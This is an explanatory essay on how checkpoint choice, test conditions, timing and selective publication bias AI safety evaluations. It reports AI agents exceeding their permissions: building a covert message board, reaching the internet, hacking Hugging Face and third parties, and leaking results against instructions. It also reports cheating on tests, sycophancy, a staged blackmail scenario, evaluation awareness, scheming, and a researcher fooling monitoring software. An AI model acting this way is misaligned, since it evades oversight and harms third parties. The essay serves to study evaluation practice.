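# Timing, conditions and selective release of results in AI safety evaluations

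## What a safety evaluation is and which decisions can bias it

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what people can make it do, when the answer is relevant to harm. Testers give the system questions, tasks or staged situations, then record and score its outputs. They seldom look inside the model. The usual reason, given in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), is that researchers do not yet understand models' internals well enough to judge safety from them, so practically every useful assessment relies on behaviour.

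The companies that build the most capable models run safety evaluations before a release and use the results to help decide whether to release the model and with what protections. They describe the results in a system card, also called a model card or model report, which is published alongside the model. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), developers sometimes give few details about how they reached their results, and evaluators told NPR that no standards govern what their own reports include or leave out. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

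Bias here means a systematic error that makes a system look safer or more dangerous to the public than it is. The error can arise without anyone lying, and more testing of the same kind would not correct it.

### From a saved model to a sentence in a system card

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its next model could break into a company's computer network with little human help. Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at successive points, and someone has to choose which of them to test. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of leading developers. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* places tests of maximum capability after the model has learned to follow instructions and before the developer adds safeguards, because models are typically most capable then. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters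 and monitoring used to prevent harmful use. Testers therefore often deliberately work on a different version of the model from the one customers will get.

The team then sets the conditions. It gives the model a scaffold, which is software that supplies tools, splits up tasks or feeds the model's outputs back to it. It also decides how much computing power the model may use and tries different wordings of the instructions. This effort to bring out a model's full ability is called elicitation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes, treats elicitation as experimentation in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) and asks evaluators to record which settings they tried and which they discarded.

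Suppose the test has 40 break-in tasks and the model gets ten attempts at each. The team could report the average success rate over all 400 attempts, or the share of tasks that the model solved at least once. If the model succeeds exactly once on each task, its average success rate is 10% and its share of tasks solved is 100%, and both figures are correct. Evaluators must also decide what counts as success, and they often leave that to a second language model.

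By now the team has results from several checkpoints and settings. It picks the ones it considers relevant, compares them with the threshold the company has set, and writes a conclusion. OpenAI concluded that two models of November 2026 "meet the Critical threshold for Cybersecurity capabilities", a sentence the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports "very low alignment risk", which is roughly the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions.

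Such a sentence is a judgement and does not follow mechanically from the scores. In the card for its later models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

### What a low score means

The break-in test is a capability test, which means it is designed to find out what the system could do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes an account in which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". It also separates competence (having the ability) from performance (showing it). A test records only performance, so a low score on a dangerous capability provides almost no reassurance unless the testers worked hard to elicit that capability.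 A high score is stronger evidence, though leaked answers or cheating can produce one.

Behaviour tests, also called propensity tests, measure what a system tends to do when nobody has asked for harm. The French AI safety centre CeSIA illustrates the difference between capability and propensity with a system that can write malicious code on request but never does so unprompted. A test of its coding ability would not measure that restraint, or vice versa. A low rate of bad behaviour is reassuring if the test situations resemble real use and the model cannot tell the two apart. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, undermines the second condition.

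In a safeguard test, the testers play the attacker and try to get past the protections. Whether a low score is reassuring depends on which measure the developer chose to report. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer within a stated number of attempts, so a low rate is reassuring, at least against attackers no more skilled or persistent than the testers. Some developers instead report the share of harmful requests that the model refused, in which case a low figure is alarming.

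The different kinds of evaluation can also interfere with each other. If a model refuses to write attack code during a capability test, its score falls even though its ability has not changed. To avoid understating danger, OpenAI counts refusals as successes, which it says gives a conservative upper bound. The commentary *GPT 6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* suggests that a few large jumps in that model's results on biological risk may be artefacts of this adjustment. If so, the adjustment has overstated the danger in those results.

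Current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), so a low score leaves considerable uncertainty even when the test is careful.

### Random error, systematic error and selection

A number in a system card can be wrong for different reasons, which need different remedies. Suppose the developer now tests the safeguards of its finished product. The true rate of harmful answers, over all the harmful requests people might plausibly send, is 10%, but the team does not know this. It draws 100 of these requests at random and sends each one once.

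Random error comes from chance in which requests are sampled. About nineteen times in twenty, the team will count between 5 and 16 harmful answers, and it can't tell whether its count is high or low. With 10,000 requests, the range shrinks to roughly 9.4% to 10.6%. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives a similar example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better.

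Now suppose that the judge model marks four of every ten harmful answers as harmless. The team will measure about 6%, and a sample of 10,000 will only make that estimate more precise. This is systematic error, which more data won't correct, so somebody has to find the faulty part. ISED mentions this kind of skewed judge and recommends that human reviewers check samples of its verdicts.

Selective release can bias a result even when every part of the evaluation works correctly. Suppose a team with a perfect judge runs the 100-request test five times, with fresh requests each time. It gets 8, 13, 10, 7 and 12 harmful answers, an average of exactly 10, but publishes only the run with 7. That run is sound, but its confidence interval accounts only for random error, not for how the team chose it. If the true rate is 10%, the lowest of five runs will average about 6.6 harmful answers, and the lowest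 of twenty about 4.8. Extra runs therefore increase the bias if the team publishes only the lowest result, though they would reduce random error if it pooled them all.

Selective release means publishing some results and withholding others depending on what they show. This can happen with whole tests, when a developer publishes those that went well and leaves out those that did not. Withholding a dataset because it contains instructions for a weapon is different, because that decision does not depend on how the model scored. The standard remedy in other sciences is pre-registration, a dated public record of how a test will be run and analyzed, made before the results are known.

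### The decisions, and the direction of the bias

Each decision between the training run and the published sentence can push the picture either way.

| Decision | How the system can look safer than it is | How it can look more dangerous than it is |
|---|---|---|
| Version and date | Testing an early checkpoint that later gains abilities | Reporting a flaw that the developer has since fixed |
| Conditions | Poor prompts, few tools, a small computing budget | A contrived scene that leaves the model hardly any harmless option |
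| Number of attempts | One try per request, when real attackers make hundreds | Presenting one success in hundreds of tries as ordinary behaviour |
| Choice among results | Reporting the best of several runs | Reporting the worst of several runs |
| Publication | A developer leaves out the tests that went badly | A critic writes up the failures and drops the tests that the model passed |

The conditions of a test are the clearest example of a choice that can bias results in either direction. If testers give the model in the break-in example a clumsy prompt and ten minutes, it will fail at tasks that a patient criminal with better software could get it to finish, and the score on the card will make a dangerous system look safe. Testers can also overstate a model's abilities. If they adjust their prompts on the same questions that they later report, they will get a score that the model could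 not match on new ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts failing to separate the questions used for adjusting prompts from those used for reporting among the most common and consequential mistakes in the field.

Unrealistic test scenarios tend to exaggerate how often a model misbehaves. Suppose a model reads that a manager will delete it within the hour, finds that manager's embarrassing emails, and has nobody to appeal to. If it threatens the manager in half the runs, the testers have learned something about how it acts when it has few options, but 50% is probably far too high as a forecast of its behaviour in an ordinary office. However, if the model recognises that the scenario is staged, it may behave better than it would in a real one, which would make the estimate too low. A reader cannot tell from the percentage alone which of these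 happened.

### How bias arises without intent

Deadlines cause some of the bias in safety evaluations. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was releasing models a month or two apart and complained that outside testers got only days. Testers who are short of time will tend to drop slow work such as elicitation, and skipping it lowers scores on capability tests, whatever result anyone wanted.

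Cost can bias an evaluation in much the same way. Additional attempts use computing power and human checks take staff time, so evaluators have to balance the number of test items and trials against a budget. Corrections cost money too. In March 2026, Anthropic found that its cheating detector had missed some cases in a web-search benchmark, and it lowered the published scores. According to a note in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the company re-verified only the best-scoring of the single-agent set-ups. The correction was under one percentage point and the benchmark has little to do with safety, but this routine saving still treated the top result differently from the rest.

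Commercial pressure can bias an evaluation even when no one orders a particular result. A team that gets an alarming result a week before launch will look for a bug, and will sometimes find one, but it has less reason to look when the result is welcome. So even though every bug the team fixes is real, the errors that remain mostly make the model look safer than it is.

### Who does the testing, and what a result is worth to them

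Developers do most of the testing, and they have the most at stake. A bad result can delay a release or oblige them to build expensive safeguards. In a keynote reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Developers do benefit from getting bad results early, since in-house testing lets them find weaknesses during training and change safety measures before deployment, as Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. They also have mixed incentives about capability scores, because a high score in hacking may bring restrictions but also shows customers that the product is powerful.

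An outside evaluator is any body other than the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's tests. Many are private firms or nonprofits. Developers benefit from hiring one because it may confirm their safety claims or build confidence in them, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* acknowledges. The evaluator usually needs the developer's goodwill to see a model before release. METR, a prominent nonprofit in the field, has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them, though NPR adds that it takes no other payment from them. Accenture, which Anthropic chose in September 2026 to provide evaluators with employee-like access, also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to companies. Gray Swan (2026), a security firm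 that tests models privately for developers, funds its public evaluations itself and retains editorial control over them. This removes one conflict of interest, but a firm that sells testing still benefits from results that make testing look necessary.

Government institutes have no product to sell, but they lose credibility if they miss a danger that later does harm. They also want people to use AI. The UK's AISI, for example, describes outside evaluators as crucial to "promoting trusted adoption of AI". An institute that depends on developers for early access also has a reason to word unfavourable findings carefully.

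Academics are the freest of the four to publish what they find, but they usually have less money for computing and less access to unreleased models. They are rewarded for publishing, and a surprising failure makes a better paper than a finding that a model behaved as its developer said. Someone who spends three months trying to break a system's safeguards without success may have nothing to submit.

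## Which version of a model is tested, and when

A developer produces a series of versions of a model, and each safety evaluation measures one of them at one moment. The developer first trains a network to predict text, then puts it through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions, use tools and work through long tasks. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. Employees often start using a checkpoint long before customers can. Later the company picks a release candidate, adds safeguards, releases it to customers and keeps changing it. Anyone who relies on an evaluation result for a different version is therefore making an assumption about what changed in between.

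### Checkpoints during training

If an early checkpoint can break into a company's network, later checkpoints from the same training run probably can too, because further training usually adds ability. For the same reason, an early checkpoint's failure is only weak evidence that the release candidate would fail.

Behaviour carries forward less well, since post-training can remove or introduce problems. Two models with a common origin can also behave differently. In its technical report on a July 2026 security incident, OpenAI described an unreleased model from the same family as its next product, Astra. It stressed that the two were distinct because their post-training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour, was different. On that reasoning, a result for one model, good or bad, is weak evidence about the other.

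Checkpoints are still worth testing even when the final version passes every test. Apollo Research is an outside evaluator that specialises in scheming, where a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Its paper *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if it meets two conditions. It must time its misbehaviour well enough that none is visible while the developers have effective oversight, and its reasoning must be too opaque for them to work out what it would have done in other circumstances. A model might meet both conditions only towards the end of training, in which case a checkpoint from the middle of the run could reveal a tendency that the final version conceals.

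Apollo says it is very uncertain about this, and nobody has yet seen such a model emerge in practice. I find its other argument easier to accept because it doesn't depend on the model scheming.

 

Developers repair many problems during a training run by returning to an earlier checkpoint, fixing a faulty reward or adding examples of better behaviour. Each repair can be sensible, but Apollo points out that together the repairs also act as training on whatever the developers check. Suppose a team notices alarming passages in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and trains the model on more pleasant examples. After enough rounds, the passages may disappear although the behaviour behind them remains. The final checkpoint will then do well on the checks that guided the repairs, and a reader who sees only its score will not know how many rounds preceded it.

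Results from the middle of a run can also make a model look worse than it is. Apollo expects some kinds of misbehaviour, such as ignoring instructions, to rise and fall during training without a sinister cause. A critic who published results from the worst checkpoint would be describing a model that no customer will use.

### Internal use

An AI model can do damage before its public release, while only employees have access to it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing just before release is not adequate for AI. It cites crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys as examples of this approach, which makes sense when the main risk is to the buyer.

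A model used only inside a company could still cause harm in several ways. Researchers often work with variants that lack the public version's guardrails, and Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how a malicious employee could use one to organise a cyberattack. Outsiders could steal a model. A model that writes the company's research code could also skew experiments, including those that shape its successor. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared these risks to those of a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and lands on people who were never passengers.

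In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted the results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The company withdrew the model, improved its safeguards and returned it to internal use. According to Transformer, the public learned of the incident at least ten weeks after it happened. A test before public release could not have prevented it, because the model had not reached that stage.

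METR has responded by assessing whole companies as well as individual models. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the main conclusion: agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. (An agent here is a model that takes many actions in a row through software tools.)

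Such an assessment can find weaknesses that testing the model alone would miss. A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for some weeks, acting as a misbehaving AI, and managed to disable or fool the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately had they also had access to the researcher's notes, which correspond to a model's written reasoning. The same checkpoint can therefore be more or less dangerous depending on what the company records and whether anyone reads it. METR considers periodic assessments of this kind much more promising for risks from misaligned models than assessing a single model when it goes public.

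### The Hugging Face intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for solutions to the test tasks. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the behaviour to May, well before the evaluation.

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. It tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. Within days, other agents were using the same service to leave notes for one another. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet. Around then, an internal team noticed an agent using the package service as a message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access.

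The next warnings came from a cybersecurity evaluation. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the package service. A monitoring alert the next day led staff to the evaluation, but the on-call team advised that stopping it was unnecessary. The agents' activity brought the service down on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it, tightened access and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, though incident-response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the message board. On 8 July, agents that had trained while the first board existed found a new way to build one. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI linked the breach to its own agents on 20 July.

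Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) claims that final-checkpoint testing could not have caught the incident. One reason to accept this is that the model that caused most of the damage was a research prototype OpenAI never meant to release, so testing that starts when a release approaches would never have started for it.

Outside evaluators did examine a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before its release, which makes it a more interesting test of Apollo's claim. In an entry dated 9 July on its *Scheming research* page, Apollo Research reported no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. Within days, agents running Sol with reduced safeguards were taking part in the intrusion. This is compatible with Apollo's finding, which was relative and so could not rule out a weakness that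 the comparison models shared. Seeking forbidden routes to a test answer also need not involve long-term scheming.

In an experiment after the incident, OpenAI also found that running a model with ChatGPT's production software and instructions could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure during this evaluation by a factor of more than 100. If that figure holds up, a test of the product customers receive could have looked reassuring while the same model remained dangerous in the company's own laboratory.

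It is harder to say whether earlier tests would have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI later searched the records of training runs that had contributed to the prototype. It found a run in which agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on. It also found a run in which the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. An evaluator who tracked only the overall rate would have missed the change. OpenAI made these searches with better methods and hindsight, so although the evidence existed, a tester in May might not have recognised it.

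Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others that its people saw at the time. More tests would not have helped much if the company had handled their results as it handled the alert of 27 June. Apollo allows for this by arguing that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. It proposes placing evaluators inside companies, a remedy in which it has an interest. Apollo was taking steps to become such an evaluator when it published the argument, and OpenAI signed an agreement with it in November.

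The outside review also left a gap. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to analyse the agents' behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their 91-page analysis was to cover only events from 7 to 13 July. That period includes the intrusion, but not the May training runs or the two alerts that came before the intrusion. The public therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of when the behaviour began and who knew about it.

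Even the company had trouble keeping track of its versions. Staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the prototype's family of models. They then found one more checkpoint from that family, which they shut down on 29 July.

### The release candidate and the released model

Outside evaluators often test a slightly different version of a model from the one that is released. Post-training may end only days before the launch, so a developer that wants outside results in its system card has to hand over an earlier version. Apollo Research is unusually open about this in its list of assessments, which describes an "early" snapshot of Claude Opus 4, "near-final" checkpoints of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking, and a "representative final checkpoint" of GPT-5.5. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it mentions only a snapshot.

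The terms "near-final" and "representative" cover very different amounts of uncertainty. A near-final checkpoint might lack one last round of training on tone, or it might lack the round that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. An evaluator with access to only one version can't check whether it is representative of another.

Apollo found in May 2025 that an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. Anthropic printed the finding in its system card, but said the snapshot had a fault that Anthropic had since largely corrected. If so, the best-known outside result about Opus 4 made the released model look more dangerous than it was. Apollo's list includes no assessment of the final version, so the evidence that the correction worked comes from Anthropic.

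A developer could narrow this gap with little extra work by repeating part of the test on the version it releases. Suppose the outside evaluator ran 200 staged situations on a checkpoint and saw bad behaviour in two of them (1%), and late training then raised the true rate to 4%. The same 200 situations would produce about eight bad runs on the released model, and two or fewer only about once in 80 repeats. The repeat would probably reveal a change this large, though it would probably miss a rise from 1% to 1.5%. It needs no new design work, and the evaluator could publish both numbers side by side.

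Public release adds differences that repeating the test would miss. Customers connect the model to their own data and tools, and their conversations run far longer than those in tests. Among millions of customers, some will also make requests that no tester thought of. A test of the release candidate can estimate how often the model misbehaves in the situations the testers chose, but nobody knows what mix of situations it will meet in use until after release.

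### How long the testers get

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, citing the same report, adds that evaluators sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. An unnamed tester called the change reckless. Another person told the Financial Times that GPT-4's testers did not discover some of its dangerous capabilities until two months into their work.

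Since then, some outside reviewers have had no access before release, some less than a week, and some more than 20 working days. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, less than two weeks after Apollo received its first checkpoint of the model. The model's output often included statements that it was probably being tested. Apollo judged that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and it declined to give a formal assessment. By contrast, Apollo's pilot project inside OpenAI is to last four months with a team of six, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That project also covers training and internal use, so its length is not directly comparable with that of a test of one release candidate.

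When testers lack time for thorough elicitation, a capability score can be much lower than it would otherwise be. Suppose the developer treats a model as dangerous once it can solve 20 of the 40 break-in tasks from the earlier example. On Monday it solves nine. On Wednesday a tester reading the records finds that a broken tool had cut some runs short, and after the repair the model solves 15. In the second week the team improves the instructions and lets the same model work for longer, and it solves 23. An evaluator with three days of access would have reported 15 and placed the model below the threshold.

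When METR tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, it warned that it had used simple scaffolds and had relatively little time, and that it expected more elicitation to produce higher scores. A system card may list such a result beside one from a much longer test without mentioning the difference.

Rushed testing can also inflate a score, because testers often discover cheating only by reading what the model did. METR found cheating in some apparently successful runs on its long tasks. For dangerous capabilities, though, failing to elicit the model's full abilities is probably the more serious problem, because developers respond to an inflated score with extra caution but may release a model whose score is too low.

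OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and that the checkpoints it tested were basically identical to the models it launched. A company with enough computing power can run 400 attempts at once, and a test that took a week of manual work may finish overnight. Automation saves less time on slower jobs, such as working out why a run failed, designing a new test for an unexpected ability, or studying whether the model helps real people with a laboratory task.

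Testing earlier checkpoints gives a developer more time than waiting for the final version, but it creates the mismatch described above. The sensible compromise is to do the slow work on earlier checkpoints, keep the prompts and tools that worked best, and use the last days before release to rerun them on the release candidate. Apollo Research adds that testing during a training run need not delay the launch, whereas every day spent testing the final checkpoint potentially does. This compromise works as long as late training adds nothing that requires a new test.

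### Updates after release

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it had become sycophantic. It flattered them, endorsed poor ideas and encouraged negative emotions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI later said that the update had done well in automated evaluations before release and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, so it had only these vague impressions to weigh against the favourable results, and it relied on the results. It also attributed part of the problem to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the influence that kept flattery in check. The user trial was poorly suited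 to detecting this problem because it measured whether users liked the model, and people often like flattery.

OpenAI made several major updates to GPT-4o's personality after its launch in May 2024 but kept the same product name, so by spring 2025 the original system card described a version that most users no longer had. The company later promised to test for sycophancy, announce even subtle updates, and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

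Nobody can repeat every test after every small change, so developers need a rule for when to test again. AISI suggests testing when a model, during training or afterwards, surpasses the previous best on general benchmarks. It also suggests testing when the system around the model changes significantly, for example when developers add web search, allow longer inputs or let customers train the model further. The three largest Western developers have each published a framework with its own rules, and those rules have become less mechanical over time. "Effective compute" in the table means the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in efficiency.

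| Framework | Earlier trigger | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Four times the effective compute, or six months of progress in fine-tuning and elicitation (version 2, 2024) | A risk report every three to six months (version 3.0, February 2026) |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Every doubling of effective compute (beta version, December 2023) | A new or updated system that could plausibly reach a danger threshold which existing safeguards do not cover (version 2, April 2025) |
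| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Six times the effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress (version 1, May 2024) | Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance (version 3, September 2025) |

Each kind of trigger misses something. A rule based on computing power is easy to check, but it can miss changes in how a model is trained. The prototype behind the Hugging Face intrusion was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for collaboration between agents. It might not have counted as new under a rule based on scale.

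Reviewing risks on a fixed schedule avoids that problem but can be too slow. Nine weeks passed between the first failed attempt to reach the internet on 8 May and the start of the intrusion on 11 July. A company that reviewed its risks every three months could have finished one review before that first attempt and not started the next until after the damage was done.

The rules that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted later are flexible enough to cover almost any important change. They also require the developer to judge whether a model has become more capable before deciding how thoroughly to test its capabilities. If a quick check underestimates the change, the developer may never run the full test. None of these triggers would have helped much with the GPT-4o update, because the frameworks deal with capabilities that could cause severe harm, and the problem with the update was a change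 in the model's manner.

A released model can also become more dangerous even if its developer doesn't change it. AISI recommends new tests after significant advances by third parties, such as the release of new agent software, because users may then be able to do more with a model than its original testers could.

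## The conditions of the test

Even if a developer stops changing a model, its safety score will depend on how the test is run. Testers decide how to word the questions, what software and tools to put around the model, how long it may work, which safeguards to leave on, what counts as a bad answer and how closely the test resembles real use.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured several of these effects on the same models. It tested Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, as they stood in February 2026, on four public benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy, and the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The models answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored evaluations. None of the benchmarks tests a dangerous capability such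 as hacking, so the results show how unstable safety scores can be, but not how unstable the most important ones are.

### Question format

Three of the four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, whereas most people type a question and read the reply. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five of the models 220 matched questions in both forms. He included some from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, for comparison. The differences in the table are based on unrounded figures.

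| Benchmark | What a high score means | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The model does not bend its opinion to suit the user | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | The model avoids common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | The model does not fall back on stereotypes | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU | The model knows the answer | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

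The question format changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points and also changed which model came first. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model on the multiple-choice questions, with 57.1% against 42.1% for Opus 4.6. On the open-ended questions, Opus 4.6 led with 75.0% against 60.0% for GPT-5.2. Either company could have truthfully claimed the better result by reporting only the format that favored its model.

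The gap on sycophancy may be large because a multiple-choice question shows the model the flattering answer, which it would otherwise have to come up with itself. On MMLU, the knowledge test, the options seem to help, since recognising a right answer is easier than recalling it. If the same is true of tests of dangerous knowledge, multiple choice will overstate what a model could tell an attacker who simply asks, but Gringras did not test this.

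The two formats also had different scorers, a program that read off the chosen letter in the multiple-choice version and a language model that judged the open-ended answers. The 19.6 points therefore combine the effects of removing the options and changing the scorer, and a lenient judge could account for part of them. An AI audit of 30 open-ended answers about bias found no lenient verdicts, but Gringras accepts that a blinded human check would be stronger. Some samples were small, with only 30 questions from TruthfulQA. Gringras classes the experiment as exploratory because he designed it after the scaffold results made him suspect that format mattered.

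### The scaffold

Gringras compared direct questioning with three simple scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's draft, and the first copy may then revise it once. In map-reduce, the model splits a question into parts, answers each part in a separate call, and combines the answers in a final call.

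ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had chosen in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, from 75.9% to 68.6% (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1). For this mix of benchmarks, that is roughly one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions, where "unsafe" includes repeating a common misconception.

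Much of the fall seems to have come from lost information. When the model split up a multiple-choice question, it usually left out the answer options. Gringras traced 150 questions, some of which had no options to begin with, and found signs of options in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step. Among the inputs to the calls that answered the parts, he found them in none of 150, 3 of 148 and 5 of 125. The final call still received the whole question, but it had to combine answers written without seeing the options.

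He then repeated 200 of the questions with the options restored for every call. Four of the five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. The lower score is still a problem for anyone who builds a product this way, but it is weaker evidence that delegating work makes a model biased or dishonest, because the scaffold had partly changed the question.

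The multi-agent scaffold had a small average effect, but its critic raised TruthfulQA scores by about 4 points and lowered BBQ scores by more than 7. Only some BBQ questions can be answered from the passage provided. On those questions, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when a critic checked for bias. A follow-up experiment suggests that the drop came from strict instructions to check for bias, which made models answer "cannot be determined" more often, even when the passage contained the answer. Milder instructions, with the same number of calls, changed accuracy by less than 4 points.

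The same scaffold also affected models differently. On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average over all five models with usable data rose by 0.4 points, so a company that relied on it would learn almost nothing about the model it planned to use.

Gringras looked for an explanation in how the models split up the questions. Many of the sycophancy questions begin with users describing themselves. When a model copied a user's politics, values or opinions into the smaller questions, its final answer was sycophantic 74.6% of the time, compared with 60.3% otherwise. Opus copied these details on about half the questions and Llama 4 on about a quarter. Copying cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek did it most often and lost only 4.2 points.

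Gringras also had an unusual conflict of interest, because he built his testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models he was testing. Small choices about prompts or how to read answers could have favoured Opus without anyone noticing. When he left Opus out, map-reduce still lowered safety by 5.6 points, but the small effects of the other two scaffolds were no longer statistically significant. Opus also lost more points under map-reduce than any other model, which is not what we would expect if the software favoured it. These results don't rule out subtler advantages, and Gringras asks for an independent team to repeat the work with software built using a different model.

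### Tools and computing budget

A model's tools determine which abilities and kinds of misbehaviour a test can reveal. A model with no internet connection cannot download hacking software or attack a stranger's computer. The ReAct scaffold in Gringras's study offered only a calculator, a scratchpad and a way to search the question's text, and the models used a tool in about a quarter of the runs that logged whether they did. The scaffold's near-zero effect on safety is therefore weak evidence about agents that can browse the web or send email.

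Giving a model more realistic tools can also create risks outside the test. In July 2026 tests, AISI let models attack a simulated computer network and gave them live internet access, as a human attacker would have. On 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the models had taken 19 actions to try to hack third parties. They had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and had created fake identities online.

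OpenAI notes that AISI had named the networks the agents could attack, but had not explicitly told them what internet use was allowed. AISI considers this a possible contributing cause of the agents' behaviour. A count of forbidden actions in such a test partly depends on how clearly the testers explained the rules. The agents' behaviour is still worrying, because few people would think that being allowed to download tools also allowed them to attack a stranger's project.

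Computing budget matters partly because models often write long reasoning, measured in tokens (short pieces of words), before they answer. Gringras had planned to allow 2,048 tokens for answers through a scaffold and 1,024 for direct answers, but a configuration error gave every set-up 1,024. He later excluded 625 empty responses, 519 of which had reached the limit. In a test of dangerous capabilities, testers would probably count an empty response as a failure, which would make the model look safer than it is.

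The same token limit could cut off one model much more often than another. On the refusal benchmark, 42% of the Gemini 3 Pro responses with detailed logs used at least 1,000 tokens in their final call, compared with under 2% for GPT-5.2.

Companies also let users choose how long a model reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports many of its misbehaviour results at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI found that Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on factual errors was especially large at very low effort settings. A comparison at one setting can therefore overstate or understate the improvement at another. Testers' limited time, covered in the previous section, restricts how many settings they can try.

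### How the answers are scored

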